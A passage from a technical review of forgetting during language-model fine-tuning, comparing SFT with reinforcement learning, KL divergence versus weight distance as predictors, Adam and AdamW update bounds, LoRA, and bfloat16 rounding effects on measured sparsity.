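They began their search for a predictor by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and they trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can. For SFT, they used worked answers generated by DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and by GPT-4o in chemistry. For reinforcement learning on the language tasks, they used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

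The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. With reinforcement learning, scores on six tests of earlier abilities hardly changed as performance on the new task improved. With SFT, those scores fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops. On chemistry, SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

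### A small model with many right answers

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a miniature version of the problem. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. The network had to answer each digit image with a digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, any of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 counted as correct. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

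In this set-up, called ParityMNIST, many different answer patterns are perfectly accurate. One SFT variant labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another picked labels at random, from 0 and 4 for even digits and from 1 and 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity. During pretraining the labels had been random among the correct digits, so the original network should give each even digit about 20% on a picture of a 4. Pushing "0" to 99.6% and the other four to 0.1% each produces a forward KL of 3.9 nats, even though the network's answers were already correct.

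The sweep produced about 500 models per method, including checkpoints. When the researchers plotted forgetting on clothing against forward KL on digits, reinforcement learning and both kinds of SFT fell on a single curve.

They also intervened on the labels. For each picture they kept the original network's relative preferences among the correct digits, dropped the incorrect ones, and drew SFT labels from the result. SFT on these labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. These experiments are better evidence than the curve, because they change the target and keep the training method. They suggest that reinforcement learning has no special protective power beyond the answers it settles on. (The toy is a generous test, though. The network had already seen the digit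 task in pretraining, so the closest perfect solution was very near to what it did anyway.)

### The comparison of predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues then fitted a separate quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures of change. The $R^2$ of each curve is the share of the variation in forgetting that it explains.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
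| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between the output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the change in a weight matrix can stretch an input. The Fisher-weighted distance counts movement more heavily in directions that alter the model's predictions on old-task inputs. It predicts forgetting surprisingly poorly given that it approximates KL on the old task, but that approximation holds only for small changes in the weights.

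All these figures come from the small network. On the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation, and the paper gives no matching figures for weight change. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. That may be right, but the claim about language models still rests on one correlation, with no other predictors for comparison.

The table omits plain L2 distance between weights, which is the quantity a ridge penalty limits, so the comparison doesn't directly test the ridge view. The fits also pool runs from different training methods. Activation change followed separate curves for different methods, so a single curve fits it badly, but it might still be informative when comparing runs of one method. Measuring output distance also doesn't guarantee a good prediction, since the L2 distance between output distributions did slightly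 worse than two of the weight measures.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why output changes on digits should predict forgetting on clothing. They did find that training steps that changed the digit outputs more, measured in KL, tended to point more in the direction that raises the loss on clothing. The neural tangent kernel offers a possible explanation. In the linear approximation, the effect of training on an old prompt's output depends on the kernel values between that prompt and the training prompts. If those values stay fixed, larger output changes on the new task bring larger changes on the old one, whatever the training algorithm.

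### Why policy gradient stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem about why reinforcement learning ends up at low KL. It concerns policy gradient methods, which include GRPO. (A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over answers.) In the three-token example from the first section, the original model gives "yes" 60%, "no" 30% and "unsure" 10%. Suppose the reward is 1 for "yes" or "no" and 0 for "unsure".

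Sample from the model and throw away the incorrect answers. What remains is "yes" with probability 66.7% and "no" with 33.3%. Among all distributions that never answer "unsure", this one is the nearest to the original in reverse KL. For any distribution $q$ over correct answers, and original distribution $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\bigr) - \ln p(\text{correct}).$$

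The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the one before it is zero only when $q$ is the filtered distribution. The distance is then $\ln(1/0.9) = 0.105$ nats. A model that always outputs "no" is just as correct, but its distance is $\ln(1/0.3) = 1.20$ nats.

Now fit the model to the filtered answers. With a reward of 0 or 1, the expected policy-gradient step points in the same direction as an SFT step on those answers. Reinforcement learning thus amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with fresh samples at every step. The theorem states that alternating the filtering and the fitting leads to

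$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^*\cap\,\Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $P^*$ the set of policies that are always correct, and $\Pi$ the set of policies the model can represent.

The assumptions are demanding. The theorem requires $\Pi$ to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two representable policies is also representable. The detailed proof instead assumes an exponential family, in which averaging the log-probabilities of two policies and renormalising gives another member. Shenfeld and colleagues concede that neural networks don't generally satisfy this second condition. The proof also assumes that every representable policy gives every answer some probability. A perfect policy gives incorrect answers zero probability, so if there are any incorrect answers, the result has to describe a limit.

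The proof also requires each fit to be exact, or the errors to add up to a finite amount. Real policy gradient fails this condition even in the three-token example, because it takes one small step and then samples again. If each answer has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact policy gradient in tiny steps until "unsure" has fallen to 1%, the model answers "yes" 79% of the time and "no" 20%. The KL-nearest split would be 66% and 33%. Both answers earn the same reward, but the model samples "yes" more often, so its score rises faster. With further training, the probability of "yes" slowly approaches 100%.

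The reverse KL at the 1% mark is 0.114 nats, compared with 0.071 for the nearest split and 1.20 for always answering "no". In this example, policy gradient therefore stays close to the original policy but doesn't find the closest solution. The theorem is also about reverse KL, although forward KL predicted forgetting better. Under forward KL, every policy that never says "unsure" is infinitely far from the original.

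An experiment on the chemistry task supports the general idea. GRPO differs from SFT by sampling from the current model and by making incorrect answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested each feature separately. A simple algorithm that trains only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which contrasts correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, behaved like SFT. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the offline methods at much lower KL.

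### KL in other experiments

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but KL predicted forgetting less well in their experiments. They compared GRPO with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and with "Self-SFT" on correct answers generated by the original model. The table gives the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, and the forward KL on the new task, which they estimated from 100 examples.

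| Model and new task | Self-SFT: drop | Self-SFT: KL | SFT: drop | SFT: KL | GRPO: drop | GRPO: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
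| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

Across these 18 models, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In every row, GRPO has both the lowest KL and the smallest drop. Of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows.

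Much of the trouble with using output change to predict forgetting comes from comparing tasks. GRPO on the arithmetic puzzles moved Llama by 70.6 nats without reducing its performance on other tasks, while SFT on instruction following moved it by 61.1 nats and reduced that performance by 26 points. Values this high suggest that KL was summed over whole responses, in which case longer answers raise the total. The kernel explanation also predicts a different curve for every task. If an old prompt's kernel values with the training prompts are ten times lower for one task than for another, the same movement on the new task shifts the old output a tenth as much. KL grows with the square of a small shift, so the output distance on the old prompt is a hundred times smaller. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL value that was safe for one task will be safe for another.

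Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) computed each of the negative correlations in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* within a single task, so task differences don't explain them. They trained instruction-tuned models on raw documents, either 5,000 invented news stories or about 3,200 biomedical texts, and measured KL per token on the training data.

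| Model and training documents | Correlation with loss of instruction following | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that each figure is based on six models. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. An observed 0.54 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, so the table neither supports nor refutes the KL view.

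In their other results, the abilities that suffered most were those the models had gained after pretraining, such as following instructions, mathematics and programming. For three of the four models, the improvement from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 or more; for Qwen3-8B the correlation was 0.56. (Both quantities include the instruction-tuned model's score, so noise in that score inflates the correlation a little.) A developer couldn't tell from average KL on news stories that mathematics is at risk and general knowledge probably isn't.

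A KL penalty also gave uneven results in these experiments. On the news stories, it preserved nearly all of Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics score, which was 37.2% before training, 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 36.2% with the penalty. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding scores were 49.9%, 24.5% and 27.6%. The penalised runs used a learning rate chosen only for performance on the new documents, so the rate may have been too high for the penalty to fully offset.

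### Weight drift as a warning sign

Even if KL is an imperfect predictor of forgetting, Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that weight distance is a useful one. They looked for warning signs by tracking how far the weights had moved, both in absolute terms and relative to their starting size, in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. (L-infinity is the largest change in any single weight.) None of these six measures differed noticeably between settings that led to catastrophic forgetting and settings that did not, and neither did the loss on the new task.

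This result fills the gap in the earlier comparison because it includes plain L2 distance and comes from models with billions of parameters. But Joshi and colleagues report it in a single sentence without figures, so we can't tell how large a difference they might have missed. They don't list KL among the quantities, so the result is evidence against weight distance but doesn't show that output distance would have predicted forgetting better.

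Evidence for weight distance tends to come from methods that change several things at once. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) blame forgetting partly on abrupt weight shifts, which they think occur when training answers differ too much from what the model would naturally write. Their method has the original model rewrite the training answers in its own style, then blends each acceptable rewrite with the answer it was based on. During training, it also keeps the trained model's predictions on its own responses close to those of the original model, which is given the blended answer as a hint. On average over three models and five subject areas, instruction-following scores were 10.2% higher in relative terms than after ordinary SFT, and scores on a general question-answering test were 18.2% higher.

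A model trained this way could well end up nearer to its pretrained weights than one trained with ordinary SFT, but that would not show that the shorter distance caused the better retention. More familiar answers produce smaller gradients, which shortens the path, and they also require a smaller change in outputs. The KL term limits output change directly. Either the familiar answers or the KL term could preserve the old abilities and reduce weight distance as a by-product.

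To isolate the cause, a researcher would have to vary weight distance while holding output change fixed, or the reverse. In the two-weight model from the first section, moving the weights far without changing the product $ab$ causes no forgetting. Weight changes can cause forgetting only by changing the outputs, though weight distance may still be a convenient proxy where it rises with output change.

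### Does the training have to be on-policy?

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. both attribute reinforcement learning's better retention to on-policy data. Chen et al. ruled out some other explanations. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. When REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, replaced GRPO, the models learned less, but forgetting mostly stayed low. SFT on data sampled from the current model at the start of each epoch also caused little forgetting, so the data need not be new at every step.

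Their Self-SFT results fit poorly with the simplest version of the theory. Correct answers sampled from the original model are draws from the KL-nearest perfect policy, by the same argument as in the three-token example, so SFT on them should be nearly ideal. Yet Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on general knowledge, and the KL reached 39.3 nats, against 4.1 for GRPO. Each prompt came with at most five sampled answers, and at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ the model probably fitted those particular answers rather than the distribution they came from. Aggressive enough training can therefore move a model far from the original even when the training data is close to it.

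Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that on-policy data isn't necessary. They also trained the Llama models from the previous section with GRPO to compare it with the lower-rate SFT runs. The table gives their tuned SFT result minus their GRPO result, in percentage points, so a positive number means SFT did better.

| New task and model | Difference on the new task | Difference on earlier abilities |
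|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| Instruction following, Llama-3.1-8B | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| General knowledge, Llama-3.2-1B | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Instruction following, Llama-3.2-1B | +3.0 | −3.6 |

Tuned SFT retains as much as GRPO for the larger model but still forgets a few points more for the smaller one. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, on Self-SFT, and found that it reduced forgetting but could not reach the same performance on the new task even after ten epochs. But they used batches of 64 or 128, compared with 16 or 32 in the tuned runs, and so took far fewer steps per epoch. Their original learning rate is also in some doubt. Their paper gives $5\times10^{-6}$ for the larger models, while Joshi and colleagues followed the released training script, which uses $5\times10^{-5}$ for Llama-3.1-8B, and reproduced the severe forgetting at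 that rate.

The learning rate also complicates a simulation that Chen and colleagues use to explain their findings. They represent old and new knowledge as two bumps in a probability distribution. A model with a single bump forgets slightly less under SFT than under reinforcement learning. A model with one bump for each kind of knowledge loses 12% of its overlap with the old bump under SFT and almost none under reinforcement learning, which moves only the other bump into place. But that SFT run used a learning rate of 0.15, while the reinforcement learning run used 0.01. With SFT at 0.01, the model had not learned the new bump when the simulation ended after 1,000 steps. The two sides disagree about whether a longer run would have learned it without forgetting. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the researchers placed the new bump further away.

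The results are closer between ordinary SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method that learns from the same example answers. In self-distillation, the model generates its own response to a prompt, and a slowly updated copy that is also given the example answer supplies the target probabilities for each token. Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods on Qwen2.5-7B for the best combined score. On chemistry, self-distillation gained 2.4 points more and forgot 1.8 points more. On tool use, the gains were identical, and self-distillation forgot 0.7 points less. On the bar exam, it was clearly better, gaining 3.4 points more and forgetting 4.5 points less.

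Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but at high rates it too caused catastrophic forgetting. On-policy training seems to make the choice of learning rate less critical, and it helps most on tasks that SFT can't learn at low rates. However, self-distillation took about 1.9 times as much computation as SFT.

None of this contradicts the KL view itself. In the ParityMNIST experiments, SFT runs and reinforcement-learning runs with the same KL forgot about the same amount, so a low learning rate and on-policy sampling could both work by keeping output distance low. KL measurements from the tuned runs would help test this, but Joshi and colleagues don't report them. Tuning also doesn't explain every discrepancy. The SFT sweep by Shenfeld and colleagues included a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with batches of 16, the same combination that preserved earlier abilities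 when Joshi and colleagues trained a larger model on tool use.

### Limiting output drift directly

If output change does the damage, a developer can limit it without reinforcement learning. Proximal SFT, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, borrows a device from PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. For each token of an example answer, it compares the token's current probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Calling the ratio of the two $r$, training maximises

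$$\min(r,\; 1+\epsilon)$$

in place of the token's log-probability. While $r$ is below $1+\epsilon$, the gradient pushes the token's probability up much as ordinary SFT would. Above it, the objective is flat and the token stops contributing.

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at 50% probability stops contributing to the gradient at 60%, and one that starts at 0.1% stops at 0.12%. If the other tokens shrink in proportion, the forward KL is 0.02 nats in the first case and 0.00002 in the second. The probabilities of rare tokens, which would produce the largest changes under SFT, therefore move the least. This resembles the lower weight Lin and colleagues gave to hard tokens, and it carries the same risk of learning unfamiliar material slowly.

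The clip does not always limit output change. A token that starts above 83% can never reach 1.2 times its starting probability, so the clip doesn't stop it from approaching 100% and driving the alternatives towards zero, where forward KL grows without bound. Training on other tokens can also push a token past its limit, because all tokens share the same weights. The method constrains only tokens in the new training answers, so how well it protects other abilities depends on the link between new-task output change and forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues propose.

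The moving reference matters most in a long run, because the limit on change resets each time a fresh copy of the model replaces the old one. Ten replacements let a token's probability grow by a factor of 6.2. Proximal SFT therefore limits how fast the outputs change between copies, whereas a KL penalty keeps pulling them back towards the original model throughout training.

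## What an update budget limits under AdamW, noise and rounding

Most fine-tuning runs have neither a KL penalty nor a clip on token probabilities. Their only restraint is the update budget, which consists of the learning rate, the number of steps and gradient clipping. The same budget lets the weights move very different distances under Adam and under plain gradient descent.

### Clipping under plain gradient descent

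For plain gradient descent, the displacement is at most the training time multiplied by the length of the longest gradient. Nobody knows that length before the run, but clipping limits it by shrinking any gradient longer than a chosen $c$ to length $c$. The displacement then can't exceed $c$ times the training time, whatever the data.

For 1,000 steps at $10^{-5}$ with $c=1$, that hard limit is 0.01. A model with 7 billion weights of root-mean-square size 0.02 has a weight norm of $0.02\sqrt{7\times10^9}$, or about 1,670, so the run can move the weights by at most 0.0006% of their norm. Hardly anyone would fine-tune a large model with plain gradient descent at such a low rate. Rates like $10^{-5}$ are meant for Adam, where 0.01 is roughly the limit on how far *each weight* can move.

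### Adam's step

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of its gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of its squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

After correcting both for having started at zero (the hats below), it changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at 0.001, the fraction is practically 1. If it stays at 1,000, the fraction is still 1. If it alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, the positive and negative values mostly cancel in $m$ but not in $v$, and with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ the step settles at about 5% of the learning rate.

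Clipping therefore limits updates much less under AdamW. If it shrinks every gradient tenfold, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ both shrink tenfold and the step stays the same. Clipping still helps against isolated gradient spikes.

A single step can exceed the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) derive a limit in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* by comparing $\hat m$, the average of past gradients, with $\hat v$, the average of their squares. With the common defaults $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, $\hat v$ gives each past gradient at least a hundredth of the weight that $\hat m$ gives it. So $\hat v \ge \hat m^2/100$, and the step is at most $10\eta$. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which several developers of large models use, the limit is $1.41\eta$ by the same argument.

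*Adam* (2014), which introduced the method, gives a lower figure, $3.16\eta$ at the default settings. One large gradient after a long run of zeros produces a step of that size, but several in a row can produce a larger one. Miahi and Belilovsky tried 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones, and the twelfth large gradient produced a step of $6.57\eta$. They expect steps in real training to stay close to $\eta$ because gradients there don't stay near zero for so long, but they haven't yet measured the ratio of step size to $\eta$ during a run.

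Large steps also can't go on for long. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) bounds the average step over a whole run, for any sequence of gradients. At the default settings, if $v$ stays level and the learning rate is constant, the bound is $1.41\eta$ over 1,000 steps and $1.05\eta$ over 10,000.

*Adam* describes the step limit as a "trust region" around the current weights. The region moves with the weights, so over $T$ steps each weight can move up to about $\eta T$.

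### A cube in place of a ball

A limit on every coordinate is a limit in the L-infinity norm. The weights can reach any point in a cube centred on $\theta_0$, and the cube's corners are $\sqrt d$ times as far from its centre as its faces are, where $d$ is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, $\sqrt d$ is about 84,000.

This changes what a short run protects. In the least-squares example, gradient flow almost closed the gap in the steep direction, of curvature 10, while hardly moving in the flat one, of curvature 0.01. Suppose each of those directions is a single weight, and replace Adam with its noiseless simplification, which moves every weight at the same speed in the direction that lowers the loss. By the time it has closed half the gap in the steep direction, it has also closed half the gap in the flat one. Full training inside a cube of half-width 0.5 around $\theta_0$ would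 end at exactly the same point. Early stopping is still equivalent to a limit on distance in this example, but the limit no longer favours the flat directions. (In a real network the curvature directions mix many weights, and the match is not exact.)

Noise restores some of the protection, so the ridge picture still holds in a much weaker form. *Adam* points out that steps shrink when a gradient's average is small compared with its fluctuations. In least squares with small random batches, the average gradient along a direction is proportional to its curvature $s$, but the noise is proportional only to $\sqrt s$. When noise dominates, Adam therefore drifts at a speed proportional to $\sqrt s$. The steep direction in the example starts out 32 times as fast as the flat one, compared with 1,000 times as fast under gradient descent and equally fast under noiseless Adam.

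### Seven billion weights

In this example, the same 7-billion-weight model trains with Adam for 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$, without weight decay. We assume that each weight's gradient keeps the same average and amount of noise throughout, and that the noise is independent from step to step.

| Gradients of each weight | Typical change per weight | L2 displacement | Share of weight norm |
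|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign at every step | 0.01 | 837 | 50% |
| Average one tenth of the noise | 0.0010 | 87 | 5.2% |
| Random signs | 0.0003 | 26 | 1.6% |

In the first row, the changes add up to $\eta T$. In the last row, each weight takes a random walk, and the typical distance is $\eta\sqrt T$. Individual steps in that row are only about 23% of the learning rate, but neighbouring steps share most of their gradients and tend to point the same way, so the total distance is the same as if the steps were independent and each had size $\eta$. The middle row is mostly steady drift with a small random walk added.

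The same budget thus allows displacements that differ by a factor of 32. Marek and colleagues write that the learning rate directly controls how far the parameters drift. Under Adam it controls the upper limit, and how close a run comes to that limit depends on how consistent its gradients are. A small dataset repeated for many epochs may well produce more consistent gradients than a varied one, so two runs with identical settings can end up at different distances from $\theta_0$.

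Learning rate and number of steps are also no longer interchangeable. Ten thousand steps at $10^{-6}$ have the same training time as the run above. The limit for consistent gradients is still 50%, but random signs now give only 0.5%. Smaller steps average out more of the noise, which might partly explain why low learning rates preserve abilities. A learning rate that falls linearly from $10^{-5}$ to zero over 1,000 steps gives 25% for consistent gradients and 0.9% for random signs.

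The assumed weight size is realistic. Miahi and Belilovsky measured a mean absolute weight of 0.0124 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0218 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the 7B model's weights followed a normal distribution, their root-mean-square size would be about 0.0155, and the limit that holds for every run would rise from 50% to 64%. Both limits are too loose to be reassuring, and the much lower figure of 1.6% depends on an assumption about gradients that the developer would have to check. It is easier to save the original weights and measure the displacement after training.

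### Weight decay pulls towards zero

AdamW, the version of Adam most often used for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This is weight decay:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\Delta_t,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is Adam's fraction. It resembles a ridge penalty, but it pulls towards zero. For a weight whose gradients cancel out, decay moves it *away* from its pretrained value.

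When a weight reaches size $1/\lambda$, weight decay shrinks it by $\eta\lambda\cdot\tfrac1\lambda=\eta$ per step, which cancels the largest push Adam can sustain. Xie and Li prove that if AdamW uses the full dataset at every step and converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with no weight larger than $1/\lambda$ in size. If the loss is convex, that point is the constrained minimum. The theorem requires $\beta_1\le\beta_2$ and a learning rate that never increases and has an infinite sum over the steps.

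They tested this on a two-layer transformer with $\lambda$ of 1 and 2. The largest weight stayed within the limit when $\beta_1$ equalled $\beta_2$, and also with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, but exceeded it with the default $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. They attribute the failure to $\eta\lambda$ being too large for $\beta_2=0.999$. Their learning rate of about 0.003 was far higher than those used in fine-tuning.

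The limit hardly matters for fine-tuning. With $\lambda=0.1$, the cube extends from $-10$ to $10$ in every coordinate, about 500 times the typical weight. In a run with a training time of 0.01, decay shrinks the weights by only 0.1%. The result on average steps is more useful because it limits movement from any starting point.

The ridge penalty of the earlier sections, which pulls towards $\theta_0$ instead, also goes by the name L2-SP, where SP is short for "starting point". With Adam it matters how a developer implements it. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ along with everything else, so weights with large or noisy gradients feel less of it. Applying it separately, as AdamW does with decay, gives every weight the same pull:

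$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\lambda\,(\theta_t-\theta_0) - \eta\,\Delta_t.$$

If Adam pushes a weight steadily in one direction, its displacement at training time $t$ is $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$. At $t=0.01$ and the usual $\lambda=0.1$, this is 0.009995, compared with 0.01 without the pull toward $\theta_0$. Halving the displacement would require $\lambda$ to be about 160. Re-centring ordinary weight decay on $\theta_0$ while keeping the usual coefficient therefore makes no noticeable difference in so short a run.

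### Distance in LoRA

LoRA replaces an original matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + \gamma BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a chosen scale. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. The optimiser updates $A$ and $B$ separately, but the model depends on them only through their product.

Replace both with single numbers, starting at $b=0$ and $a=1$, and set $\gamma=1$. Moving to $b=0.1$, $a=1$ changes the weight by 0.1, and so does moving to $b=1$, $a=0.1$. The distance travelled by the two factors is 0.1 in the first case and 1.35 in the second. Moving to $b=0$, $a=5$ covers a distance of 4 and changes nothing. A sensible comparison with full fine-tuning therefore uses the size of $\gamma BA$, which needs little computation:

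$$\|BA\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}\bigl(B^\top B\;A A^\top\bigr).$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the L2 norm of a matrix's entries. For rank 8, the right-hand side multiplies two 8 by 8 matrices, however large the original matrix is.

In LoRA, Adam's per-step limit applies to the factors $A$ and $B$, so the limit on their product can grow faster than linearly with the number of steps. If $B$ starts at zero, the entries of $A$ start no larger than $a_0$, and no entry of either factor moves by more than $D=\eta T$, then an entry of $BA$ at rank $r$ is at most $rD(a_0+D)$. With rank 8, $a_0=0.01$ and a learning rate of $4\times10^{-4}$, as in the LoRA runs of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, this limit is 0.016 after 100 steps and 1.3 after 1,000, which is more than 60 times a typical weight. Real runs will stay far below that because their gradients change direction between steps, but training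 few parameters does not guarantee a short distance from the pretrained weights.

In LoRA, ordinary weight decay on the factors does pull the model towards the pretrained weights $W_0$, because the model returns to $W_0$ when $B$ shrinks to zero.

### Updates that rounding hides

Language models commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Around 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. If the training code keeps its only copy of the weights in bfloat16, adding a step of 0.00001 gives a result that rounds back to the old value, because the step is much less than half that gap. Even 1,000 such steps in the same direction leave the weight unchanged. In the 7-billion-weight example, only weights smaller than about 0.004 could move.

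Most training code avoids this by keeping a master copy of the weights in float32, a much finer format, and rounding it to bfloat16 for the computation, so small steps accumulate. If a weight starts at the bfloat16 value nearest 0.02 and moves in steps of 0.00001 in the same direction, its bfloat16 copy stays the same for six steps and changes at the seventh.

Rounding is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and related methods had left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They attribute the difference mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces. SFT on a model's own filtered answers left 91% of the weights unchanged,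 while preference training on unfamiliar answers left about 7% unchanged. Clipping and KL penalties made little difference. When they repeated a run and trained only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model.

Shenfeld and colleagues found the same sparsity in bfloat16, but when they repeated the reinforcement learning in float32, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical. In their runs, then, the number format caused some weights to stay unchanged.

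Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements support this reading. In their reinforcement-learning runs, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. They also note that reinforcement learning typically uses lower learning rates than SFT. In the 7-billion-weight example, with random signs, 1,000 steps and a float32 master copy, lowering only the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ raises the share of weights near 0.02 that keep the same bfloat16 value from about 15% to about 95%. These figures are close to those reported for SFT and reinforcement learning, respectively, so the learning rate alone could explain much of the difference.

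This doesn't refute Mukherjee and colleagues, since familiar data might also make gradients cancel more. But their intuition that familiar text requires only small updates doesn't directly apply to Adam, whose updates depend little on the size of the gradient. They also rely partly on published models whose training settings are not always available, so the learning rate may have differed along with the data.

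Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, criticise the test that Mukherjee and colleagues used, which counts two values as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$. The spacing between bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight, so a weight near 0.001 can change to the next value and still count as unchanged. With a test for exact equality, and mostly newer models, they still found more weights unchanged after reinforcement learning (36% to 92%) than after SFT (0.6% to 19%). *Sparsity Curse* (2026) uses the fixed threshold and also reports fewer changed weights after reinforcement learning.

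When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared, as the rounding explanation predicts. But they argue that precision can't be the only cause, because the training software they studied keeps its optimiser state in float32. They also found that five runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that the original model steers reinforcement learning towards certain weights, and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

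The 95% above already assumes a float32 master copy, which weakens the first argument. Rounding could also account for part of the overlap, because small weights have finer spacing and the same ones would tend to show a change in every run. Rounding less obviously explains the regular bands of rows and columns that Zhu and colleagues saw, so some real steering seems likely.

The dispute matters less for weight distance than one might expect from the percentages. In the run at $10^{-6}$, the float32 weights move by 0.16% of their norm. After rounding, 95% of the weights are unchanged, but each of the others changes by 0.00012, so the total displacement is still 0.14% of the norm.

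## Why equal weight changes can produce unequal behaviour changes

Suppose a developer has measured how far a run moved the weights and wants to know how much the outputs could have changed. There is a guarantee for this. Within any bounded region where the model is smooth, some number $C$ exists such that

$$|f_{\theta_0+\delta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)| \;\le\; C\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every displacement $\delta$ that stays in the region. $C$ is a Lipschitz constant. The guarantee holds for any direction of movement and any optimiser, whether or not the model is nearly linear. The trouble is the size of $C$.

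### A guarantee for the worst direction

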